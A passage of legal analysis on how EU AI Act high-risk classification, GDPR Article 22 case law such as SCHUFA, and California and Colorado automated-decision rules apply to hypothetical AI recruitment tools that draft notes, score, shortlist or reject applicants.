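The association also suggests that a system should not count as high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically developed for high-risk uses. But practically every assistant is presented that way, including one whose provider runs advertisements showing a recruiter ranking applicants with it. Under Article 3(12), sales materials help define a system's intended purpose, and the suggested rule would take that role away from them.

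A better version of the objection is that compliance would be costly. An assistant that is high-risk because its provider sells it for everything would have to meet the requirements for every listed use it could foreseeably serve, from marking exams to assessing creditworthiness. Few providers could document its accuracy for all of these. Providers would probably exclude the listed uses instead, even though some customers want them. DLA Piper observes that many providers advertise their assistants for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions, so they would lose sales by excluding these uses. How many assistants become high-risk therefore depends on how providers market them by 2 December 2027, when the duties begin.

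Small developers have a different concern. ACT | The App Association's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asks the Commission to confirm that what counts is a product's stated purpose, not the theoretical capabilities of the model inside it, and cites paragraph 12 in support. If a small company builds an invoice-checking tool on a general-purpose model and states that purpose clearly in all its materials, the model's ability to compare CVs should not make the tool high-risk. The draft supports this because paragraph 12 applies to how the provider presents the finished system, so it protects developers of narrow products more than it threatens them.

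### The objection that careful drafting permits escape

Critics can also object that paragraph 12 requires too little of providers. Suppose a provider removes every mention of recruitment from its website, adds "not for assessing job applicants" to all its documents and trains its sales staff to repeat the phrase. The assistant still compares CVs as well as before, and recruiters still have access to it, but under paragraph 77 it cannot be high-risk. Paragraph 12 does not oblige the provider to make the assistant refuse requests to compare CVs, or to find out how often customers make them.

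Gardhouse and colleagues see a risk that systems with considerable effects on people will fall outside the Act's main duties because of how providers describe them. They welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity", but the clarity concerns how thorough an exclusion has to be. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights organisation CDT Europe pointed out that general-purpose models may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider did not intend this, and asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on the provider's responsibilities.

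The Commission has three possible replies. The weakest is that, to exclude a use, a provider must give up advertising it as well as add a clause. This requirement deters providers that need recruiters as customers from claiming the exclusion, but does little to deter one whose assistant is so well known that recruiters will use it without any advertising.

The Commission can also reply that the duties do not disappear, because an employer that uses the assistant to screen applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system. This is legally correct, but the employer did not build the assistant and may not realise that it has taken on those duties.

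The best reply is that guidelines cannot change the definition. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the provider's intention and materials, and the legislators did not adopt the Council's rule that the possibility of high-risk use was sufficient. If the Commission disregarded a provider's consistent exclusion of high-risk uses because people were likely to ignore it, it would reintroduce much of that rule through a non-binding document, and BSA's complaint about a capability test would be justified. The Act does leave a gap, but only the legislators can close it.

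A good-faith requirement would be one way to narrow it. Under the Council's 2022 text, a provider's exclusion counted only if made in good faith. The DIHK also raises good faith in its statement, but as a protection for companies. It wants those that document their systems honestly to be able to rely on their own assessment, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. A provider could meet this standard by describing its intentions truthfully, even if it knew that many customers were ignoring its limits.

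### Two sets of marketing for one assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant to businesses and is choosing between two sets of materials for the same software.

| Material | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "One assistant for every team" | "Drafts, summarises and translates office documents" |
| Web page for HR departments | A retailer's recruiters tell how they cut 900 applications to 40 in an afternoon | Examples of job advertisements and holiday policies |
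| Sales demonstration | Ranks ten sample CVs | Summarises a contract |
| Instructions for use | No limits | "Do not use to assess, compare or filter applicants or employees", followed by the other high-risk uses in plain words |
| Terms of service | Customers may not use the assistant for employment decisions | The same limits as in the instructions |

With set 1, the assistant's intended purpose includes a listed use. The Commission could reach this result without the rule about broad presentation, because the recruiters' story and the demonstration are promotional materials that specify the filtering and ranking of applicants. The clause in the terms of service does not change the result, and stricter wording would not change it either. The company would have to withdraw the story and change the demonstration.

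With set 2, the assistant is probably not high-risk. The headline is fairly broad, but the limits are specific and consistent, and the examples don't contradict them. The recruiter who pastes in a CV still gets the sentence about the missing skills, but she is misusing the product. The job advertisements are the only example that raises doubt, because they involve recruitment. Freshfields reports that the draft treats writing job descriptions from a recruiter's own specifications as a narrow procedural task, which qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. The company can probably keep the example if it is prepared to defend that classification.

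A third set would be harder to judge. The company could remove the recruiters' story and the CV demonstration from set 1 but keep the headline and the clause in the terms of service. No material would then mention screening applicants except to forbid it. But "every team" still includes the recruitment team, and the limit appears in only one document, which many users will never open. The requirement to describe limits across all materials suggests that this assistant is high-risk. The company could reply that the Commission rejects a terms-of-service exclusion only where the rest of the presentation promotes the use, and that a general slogan promotes no particular use. The Commission has the better argument if it holds companies to its own word "consistently", but neither result is certain.

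The final guidelines could settle this with an example. BSA asked for examples of contractual and documentary limits that would suffice, and the DIHK asked for sample wording, a self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information that defines an intended purpose. These requests are more useful than the demand to delete part of paragraph 12, because they would leave the test unchanged and help providers that want to comply with it.

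### Status of the draft

The Commission was supposed to publish the draft by 2 February 2026 but published it on 19 May. A submission by the campaign group Access Now shows that the Commission's first consultation, in June and July 2025, had already asked how intended purpose relates to general-purpose systems. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 June 2026, but the Commission extended it to 23 July after stakeholders asked for more time, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

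The Commission had published no final version of the classification guidelines by early December 2026, so paragraph 12 has not changed. The Commission also plans to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before adopting the guidelines. The Board met on 18 November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not mention the guidelines among the meeting's topics. The next meeting is expected in early March 2027. The planned adoption by the end of 2026 therefore looks doubtful, unless the Commission consults the Board between meetings.

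## When assistance counts as influencing a decision

A system with a use listed in Annex III is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it. That article exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. The vendors of products A, B and C could all argue that their software merely assists a recruiter, who makes the decision. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the kind of assistance the software gives.

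The exemption applies only to AI systems classed as high-risk because of their use, so the provider of AI in a medical device or a toy cannot rely on it. Where it applies, it removes the high-risk duties of both the provider and the deployer.

### The four conditions

A provider can claim the exemption if it intends the system to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
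- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a use in Annex III

The European Commission treats this list as exhaustive in its draft classification guidelines. It also wants each condition interpreted narrowly, because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights.

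A narrow procedural task typically changes the form of information without judging it. In one of the Commission's examples, software for visa files can scan documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It no longer counts as performing a narrow procedural task if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides some of them, ranks them in a way that evaluates them, or suggests next steps. Folders also sort documents into categories, but an official will probably read a document labelled "less useful" last or not at all.

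Software improves completed human work if a person has already reached a result and the software only verifies or refines it. Recital 53 gives the example of improving an already drafted text. The European Commission also includes software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work, but adds that an improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned. Taken literally, this condition would exclude many useful checks. For example, an applicant may get an interview because the software points out that the recruiter overlooked a certificate. The condition makes more sense if it only stops the software from substituting its own result and still allows the recruiter to correct hers.

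Software that looks for patterns in past decisions has somewhat more freedom. It may compare a completed assessment with earlier ones, and a person may then change that assessment after a proper review. The reviewer must consider what went into the original assessment as well as the software's finding, so the software has to give information about each discrepancy, not just flag it. The software must not derive criteria from old decisions and propose a new assessment. The European Commission's recruitment example is a bias audit of past hiring decisions using anonymised data.

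A preparatory task comes before the assessment and has very little potential effect on it. Recital 53 lists indexing, searching, processing and linking. In the Commission's example, a system gives an official who decides on public benefits references to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. The system can be exempt because it supplies general information and does not evaluate the claimant's case. A specific recommendation, such as to refuse the claim, would not be preparatory, because the Commission considers it to play a decisive role.

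Search tools are hard to classify. The European Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but it classifies as high-risk a sourcing tool that returns a shortlist of people matching criteria such as years of experience. In both cases a recruiter enters criteria and gets a list of names. The Commission probably treats them differently because AI only organises the information in the database, whereas in the sourcing tool it also selects the people. If the database's vendor replaced keyword search with a language model that answers "find me experienced welders", the product would be hard to distinguish from the sourcing tool.

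### Material influence

Under Recital 53, a system does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, "whether human or automated". Influence on a recruiter's decision therefore counts as much as influence on an automated one. A provider cannot know before a system is on sale whether its output will change the result for a particular applicant, so it has to look at the part the output will play in the decision. For preparatory tasks, the European Commission considers the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision.

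The Commission uses material influence to interpret the exemption's four conditions, not as a fifth condition. In its recruitment examples, it repeatedly gives material influence as a reason for refusing the exemption.

This means that a system that evaluates job applicants will almost never be exempt. The European Commission considers that evaluating candidates already implies an appreciable influence on the decision. It is hard to imagine an influence that is appreciable but not material. None of the exempt recruitment tools in the draft evaluates candidates. Besides the CV database and the bias audit, the draft exempts tools that check professional accreditations against official registers, schedule interviews or send personalised acknowledgements of applications.

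*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the legislators and the Commission define the tiers by assessing risk in the abstract, and that the exemption in Article 6(3) then lets providers declassify a system that poses no significant risk in its concrete application. The paper treats the four conditions for the exemption as indications that such a risk is absent, and notes that the Act defines no general criteria. The Commission, however, says that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the conditions.

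The difference would matter if the vendor of product B had good evidence that the product's scores were accurate and unbiased. If the exemption requires a concrete assessment of risk, the vendor could at least try to use this evidence. On the Commission's reading, the evidence would not affect the tier, because scoring people is neither procedural nor preparatory. On the same reading, a CV database that misreads one certificate in ten could be exempt, even though some applicants would lose an interview because of its errors.

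The Commission's reading is cruder but easier to supervise. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating it in either the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines. They warn that providers who choose their own method could engage in "risk hacking" and place their systems in too low a tier. A closed list of tasks gives providers no risk score to manipulate, though they can still describe the task favourably.

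### Human involvement

Human involvement does not affect whether a system has a listed use because, according to the European Commission, it cannot change the provider's intended purpose. Article 14 of the Act supports this conclusion. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight made a system no longer high-risk, a provider could avoid all the high-risk requirements by meeting one of them.

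Human involvement matters to the exemption only as evidence of what task remains for the system. A provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve each output. The Commission gives the example of a matching tool whose rankings recruiters may review, override or supplement, but which is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Another example is a background check that labels some applicants "high risk". The process formally includes human review, but recruiters may exclude those applicants before anybody opens their files.

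The order of the work matters more than the amount. If a recruiter reads an application, writes her assessment and then has product A correct the wording, the product improves completed human work. If product A writes the assessment, it has still evaluated the applicant first, even if she spends an hour checking it, and she may defer to it.

The AI Act puts product C, which leaves the decision to a recruiter, in the same tier as product D, which does not. This can seem unfair to careful vendors, because the classification gives them no reason to prefer C. Data protection law does give them one, through its separate rules on solely automated decisions. But a vendor has to classify its product before supplying it, when it cannot know how closely each customer's recruiters will check the output. A short-staffed employer could reduce a thorough review to a single click without changing the software.

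### Profiling

A system that meets one of the four conditions is still high-risk if it performs profiling. The AI Act takes this concept from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always process data automatically, and recruitment tools nearly always use personal data, so most disputes will be about whether the system evaluates anybody.

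According to the European Commission, an evaluation must include some form of prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. Profiling someone other than the applicant also counts, so software that looks for deviations in hiring patterns loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Product A may profile applicants even though it only drafts a note. The sentence "lacks two of the five required skills" is a conclusion about a particular person, and the Commission's examples of profiling include inferences about somebody's "ability to perform a task". Reaching that conclusion also requires judgement, for instance about whether three years in a hospital kitchen count as experience in food safety, and whether an applicant who doesn't mention a skill lacks it.

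The vendor could reply that the product only compares two lists, like the accreditation checker, which the European Commission exempts even though it processes personal data and reports whether an applicant holds a credential. This is a good argument for a product that searches for an exact licence or degree title and reports that "the application does not mention a forklift licence". It is weaker for product A, whose sentence depends on interpretation and describes the applicant, not the document. Rewording the sentence would not be enough, because in the Commission's view the purpose of a classification determines whether it involves conclusions about people.

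It is also unclear whether unintended remarks about people count as profiling. Under Article 6(3), a system loses the exemption if it "performs" profiling, but the Commission's test is whether the provider intends it to evaluate people. A model told to summarise neutrally may occasionally add that an applicant is "impressive". An authority could call this profiling based on the Act's wording, but under the Commission's test it would be a fault in the product. The Commission's test fits better with the rest of the classification rules for Annex III, which depend on intended purpose. But a provider that knew about such remarks and did nothing would struggle to argue that it did not intend them.

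### The four hiring products

| Product | Does one of the four conditions apply? | Profiling? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: draft note | Probably not. The note assesses an applicant against the job requirements before a recruiter has done so. | Probably, but less clearly if the note only reports what the application mentions | Probably high-risk |
| B: score | No. A score evaluates the individual case, and the Commission does not regard scoring as a narrow procedural task. | Yes. It predicts success in the job. | High-risk |
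| C: shortlist | No. It selects among applicants, and the recruiter's confirmation does not change that. | Yes. It judges how suitable they are. | High-risk |
| D: automatic rejection | No. It determines the outcome. | Probably, because it relies on the same judgement about skills as product A | High-risk, with or without profiling |

Only the vendor of product A has a realistic case for the exemption. The main obstacle is that the note compares an applicant's skills with the job description, which probably also makes it a listed use. The European Commission distinguishes such comparisons from converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories, which can be preparatory. Recruiters presumably buy product A to read fewer applications in full, so the note would replace the reading on which they would otherwise base their own opinion. This weakens an objection the vendor could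 raise, that the note restricts nothing because a recruiter can delete the draft.

### One more line in the prompt

Product A's tier can change with the instructions its vendor writes for the model. In a more cautious version, the built-in prompt could be "Summarise the applications for this vacancy", and each note could list an applicant's qualifications and previous jobs in a fixed order. The vendor could plausibly claim that this is a preparatory task, because the notes reorganise information, much as the CV database does, and do not assess anybody. The claim could still fail, because a summary may select facts by their relevance to the vacancy. The vendor could reduce this risk by withholding the job advertisement from the model and specifying which facts every note must contain.

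Now the vendor changes the prompt to "Summarise the applications for this vacancy and say who fits best". The model, the applications and most of the output stay the same, but the output now ends with a specific recommendation. It puts one applicant above the others, which requires judging each person's suitability. None of the four conditions covers this, and the profiling exclusion would apply even if one did, so the whole product becomes high-risk, including the summaries.

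The European Commission reaches a similar result for software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's specifications. The software loses its exemption if it can also evaluate CVs against the description and recommend suitable candidates.

### Prompts that users write

A vendor that adds the line itself knows about the change and can reclassify the product before supplying the new version. If a recruiter types the same words into an open text box, nobody reclassifies the product. This is a serious objection to using the exemption for general-purpose tools, because the provider must classify the system before supply, but a user can later turn a clerical task into a ranking of people by adding five words.

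Each of the four conditions concerns a task that the provider intends the system to perform, so the law does not classify individual prompts. A recruiter who asks for a ranking that the vendor has consistently excluded is misusing the product, but her request does not change the risk tier in which the vendor supplied it. Providers can therefore classify a system before supplying it, although customers could still use an exempt tool for the same work as a high-risk one.

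The provider can also limit the tool's functions by replacing the text box with a button, processing one application at a time and blocking any output that ranks or recommends people. Such limits suit product A, whose customers want one function, and they would support the vendor's account of the product's purpose. They suit a general assistant much less, because its customers are paying for the open text box. Its provider would need a filter that blocks "which candidate fits best" but allows "which quotation fits best", and users could get around it by rephrasing their requests.

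It is not entirely clear whether the exemption depends on such limits. In the job description example, the European Commission refers to a function "allowing" the software to affect the application process, and an authority could read an open text box as such a function. But in a footnote the Commission says that systems for evaluating tenders are not high-risk just because they are "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed person, as long as their use does not in fact amount to selecting the person rather than the proposal. The two passages are compatible if a function is something the provider has built or advertised for a purpose, rather than anything the model can do on request. On this reading, an open text box does not by itself rule out the exemption, but a suggested prompt beneath it, such as "Compare these candidates", would.

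### Self-assessment, registration and correction

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Before supplying the system, they must document its intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not perform profiling. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes them as a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which national authorities should also follow. A provider that departs from the guidelines should explain why in its documentation.

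The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have dropped this duty as an excessive burden, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament and Council kept it because they considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They did shorten the entry, so providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the member states where the system is available, though they must still state which condition they rely on.

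Without the summary, the database is much less useful to outsiders. A rejected applicant could learn that the vendor of product A considers its task preparatory, but not why. The provider keeps the full reasoning in its documentation, which national authorities can request. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation through those authorities if they need it for their work.

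These duties give a vendor with a weak case for the exemption a reason to deny that its product has a listed use at all. The provider of a tool that merely acknowledges applications by email has to write an assessment and register the tool, because the European Commission treats it as a listed but exempt use. A vendor that claims its product is outside Annex III does neither, so authorities will not find the product in the database.

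Article 80 allows market surveillance authorities to correct a provider's self-assessment. They can evaluate the classification, require the provider to bring the system into compliance and request corrective action. The AI Office has these powers if a model developer sells its own recruitment product. A national authority that has good reason to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office to intervene, and under the 2026 amendment the AI Office must state within four months whether it will.

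Authorities can also impose penalties if they find that a provider misclassified a system to circumvent the high-risk rules. Circumvention will be difficult to prove against a provider that has documented a reasonable argument for its classification, even if the argument turns out to be wrong. In a borderline case such as product A, the vendor is more likely to face an order to comply than a fine for circumvention.

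## When a score or suggestion is legally a decision

Two employers buy product B, which scores job applicants. At the first, recruiters read every application and look at the score only afterwards. At the second, a recruiter signs each rejection, but nobody with a score below 40 has ever had an interview. The AI Act puts the product in the same tier in both cases, because the tier depends on the vendor's intended purpose. Data protection law and new laws in California and Colorado can treat the two employers differently, because they depend on how organisations actually reach their decisions.

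### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention", the second of which matches Product D.

Such decisions are lawful in three situations: the person has given explicit consent, EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards, or the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a data controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

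An employer using product D could argue that it has no other way to fill a vacancy that attracts tens of thousands of applicants. It could also ask applicants for consent, but consent must be freely given, and an applicant may fear that she won't get the job if she refuses.

A case about credit scores shows that Article 22 may cover products B and C even when a recruiter makes the final decision, although the word "solely" seems to exclude them.

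### The SCHUFA judgment

The 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA sends its business customers scores that estimate, for example, how likely a consumer is to repay a loan. It assigns the consumer to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed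 to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the scores. It was less clear that a score is a decision at all, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not define "decision" but uses the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. On the effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. Producing a score is therefore itself a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

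The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, anyone subject to an automated decision can ask the controller for meaningful information about the logic involved. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might owe it but generally would not have it. This is a good reason for requiring the scorer to explain its scores, but a less convincing reason for calling a score a "decision", because SCHUFA had no loan to grant or refuse.

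The CJEU did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a credit score before producing the score counts as a decision. Suppose a bank clerk studies each file for twenty minutes but gives the score more weight than anything else. The bank's refusal is then not solely automated, but the production of the score still is, and the Court applied the condition of sole automation to that step. On the judgment's wording, SCHUFA, which produced the score, may therefore still have made a decision. A narrower reading would limit the judgment to banks that refuse almost automatically, as in the case before the Court. The judgment supports both readings, since it also refers to the score's "determining role".

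A score seems to count as a decision even if the people using it rely on it only to reject applicants. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about insufficient scores and refusals, so banks might still have examined customers with good scores closely. By the same logic, product B's score could be a decision about applicants who score below 40, even if the employer interviews everyone else at length and never looks at their scores again.

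### Duties that depend on the customer's conduct

SCHUFA's duties thus depend on how its customers use its scores, whatever SCHUFA itself intends. If a bank rejects everybody whose score is below a threshold, SCHUFA has made a decision by producing the score. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, and the CJEU considers this a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to object first. If SCHUFA sends the same score to a bank that hardly uses it, SCHUFA has not made a decision.

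A scorer therefore has to find out how its customers use its scores. It could ask them for refusal statistics or forbid automatic cut-offs in its contracts with them. It could also assume that all of them draw strongly on the scores, but it would then need an exception for every score. The contract exception is a poor match for credit agencies, because they usually have no contract with the people they score. In OQ's case, the possible basis for an exception was a German statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the statute, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their production.

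In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows reads the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. This need not include every vendor of recruitment software. SCHUFA was a controller that passed scores to other controllers, but a vendor that runs product B only on an employer's applications and under the employer's instructions is normally a processor, meaning it handles the data on the employer's behalf. The employer is then the controller for both the score and the rejection, and cannot say that somebody else made the decision. It is uncertain whether the score would also count as a separate decision in that case, because the CJEU based its concern about circumvention on three parties being involved.

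A vendor that keeps its own database of candidates and sells scores to many employers looks much more like SCHUFA. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model does not normally send employers assessments of named people on its own behalf, so the judgment offers little support for treating the developer as the decision-maker.

The reasoning may also apply to text. If recruiters reject nearly everybody whose draft note from product A says "lacks two of the five required skills", the note has the same role as an insufficient credit score. The CJEU was dealing with a probability value, so applying its judgment to text would extend it modestly. Without that extension, a scorer could avoid Article 22 by putting its results into words. With it, product A's output could be both "content" under the AI Act and a decision under the GDPR.

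### What the scorer must explain

In a later case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, but it was still unclear what the company had to do in practice.

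According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, says the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can tell which of her data it used. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. If the explanation would involve trade secrets, there can be closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company in SCHUFA's position can therefore no longer refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrecy.

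The words "actually applied" matter because the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer may have differed from the result of its actual profiling. According to Mondaq, the CJEU held that the company must also explain any discrepancy between the two.

This requirement is hard to meet when a language model generates the score itself. Suppose product B starts at 100 and deducts 15 points for each required skill the model finds missing. The vendor can tell an applicant that she lost 30 points for two missing skills, and she can reply that page two of her CV mentions one of them. If the vendor has the model generate a number between 0 and 100, it can disclose the prompt and the input but may not know what produced the number. It could prompt the model to explain the score, but the explanation would be newly generated text and might not match the process that led to the score. Article 22 and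 the right to an explanation thus give vendors a reason to prefer simple, fixed scoring rules.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 in a part of its Digital Omnibus separate from the regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026. The changes would let controllers rely on the article's exceptions even if a human could have made the decision instead. They would not settle whether a score is a decision, but they would help an employer that uses product D and relies on the contract exception, because an applicant could no longer object that a recruiter was available to read her application.

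The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have had doubts too. Their representatives were due to discuss the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 27 February 2026. The compromise draft described in EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) appears to leave out the changes to Article 22's structure. That early working text shows the direction of the Council's discussions in spring 2026, but Parliament must also agree to the final wording.

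### California: replacing the human decision

California's rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she

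- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology cover "significant decisions", including decisions to provide or deny employment opportunities (Wilson, 2025, *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 (CPPA, 2025, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*). According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, employers must give applicants advance notice of why and how they use the technology, how applicants can access information about it, and how they can opt out. Where an exception to the opt-out applies, the notice must explain how to appeal to a human reviewer.

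An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. In the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which records the agency's answers to public comments, critics of the change said that people tend to over-rely on automated systems and that a glance from a human would now be enough to escape the rules. They said businesses had already done this to get around New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The agency replied that the definition sets a performance-based standard and that a reviewer who has to analyse an output must devote the necessary time and resources to it. Some businesses worried instead that reviewing all "relevant" information might be impossible. The agency answered that a reviewer need not examine "all" information.

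The agency's standard is demanding if somebody enforces it. A recruiter who gets through 300 scored applications in four hours has 48 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to analyse a score and the CV it is based on. But the employer is the first to assess whether its recruiters are sufficiently involved. If it believes they are, it sends no notice, and applicants may never learn that there was a score to question.

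A recruiter using Product C may carefully examine the ten people on the shortlist and never open the other 290 applications. She is then involved in choosing among the ten, but arguably not in rejecting the rest. The CPPA refused to exempt the "search term software" that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates, and said the rules would apply if a business used it to make a significant decision without human involvement. A shortlist can therefore fall under the California rules even if a person chooses whom to hire from it.

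### Colorado: materially influencing the decision

Colorado has a lower threshold. A 2026 law covers technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about employment, insurance or a loan. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI Act and its duties for high-risk systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

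The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems uses the same expression, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines it in the statute. The output must be a more than minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The law lists constraining, ranking, scoring and recommending among its examples of such effects. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

A sufficiently involved human reviewer takes the technology outside California's rules, but not Colorado's. In Colorado, a rejected applicant can ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The employer must also announce its use of the technology beforehand and describe the technology's role in plain language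 within 30 days of an adverse outcome.

Colorado's approach is better for applicants, because they learn about the technology without anybody first having to judge how diligent the recruiters were, but careful employers have to send the same notices as careless ones. The right to correct errors also covers only inaccurate personal data, not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could correct a false statement that she has no forklift licence, but not a score of 35. It is less clear whether she could correct the statement "Lacks two of the five required skills".

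Product A might benefit from an exclusion for systems that summarise information for human review, but not if it produces a score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. A conclusion about missing skills is an inference, so the note falls outside the exclusion if it influences who gets an interview. Another exclusion covers chatbots that give consumers information or generate content, but a clause in the terms of use is not enough in Colorado either. An acceptable use policy must ban using the output in consequential decisions, and nobody may have advertised, configured or intended the chatbot for such decisions.

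Under the law, a vendor's duties depend on both actual and intended use. A developer must give an employer documentation only if it marketed, configured or sold the technology to materially influence consequential decisions. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position could not limit its GDPR duties in this way.

The start date was still uncertain in May 2026. The AI company x.AI had challenged the old law in federal court and signalled that it would again seek an injunction. The Davis Wright Tremaine account quotes a court order that bars the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling on that request. The attorney general can adopt rules that define "materially influence" more precisely.

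| Test | Whose conduct matters | Product B: score | Product C: shortlist | Product D: automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR: a solely automated decision, which can be a score on which the recipient draws strongly | The recipient's, even if the duty falls on a separate scorer | A decision if the employer draws strongly on it | Probably a decision if recruiters almost always follow it | A decision, and unlawful unless an exception applies |
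| California: technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The employer's, especially its reviewers' | Covered if no qualified reviewer analyses the score | Covered if nobody properly reviews the list, and arguably for applicants left off it unread | Covered |
| Colorado: the output materially influences the decision | The employer's, and for the vendor's duties also the vendor's marketing and configuration | Covered unless the score has only a trivial role | Covered in normal use | Covered |

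### Evidence on whether reviewers decide

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study, examined how biased recommendations affect the people who receive them. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates. *BiasLab* also cites an earlier study of CV screening that found racial bias in language models, which favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases.

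The 90% figure is the highest rate, not the average. Agreement alone would not prove much, because a recruiter who agrees with an accurate tool nine times out of ten may have reached the same conclusions without it. The comparison with unaided choices is more informative because it indicates that the recommendations changed whom people selected.

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were openly sceptical of AI could default to accepting its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent. An employer therefore cannot show that its recruiters decide independently just by pointing to their experience.

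These findings are most relevant to Colorado's test, which depends on whether an output affected the outcome. An experiment comparing outcomes with and without AI measures this effect across a group of people, but it cannot show whether AI changed the result for one applicant at one employer.

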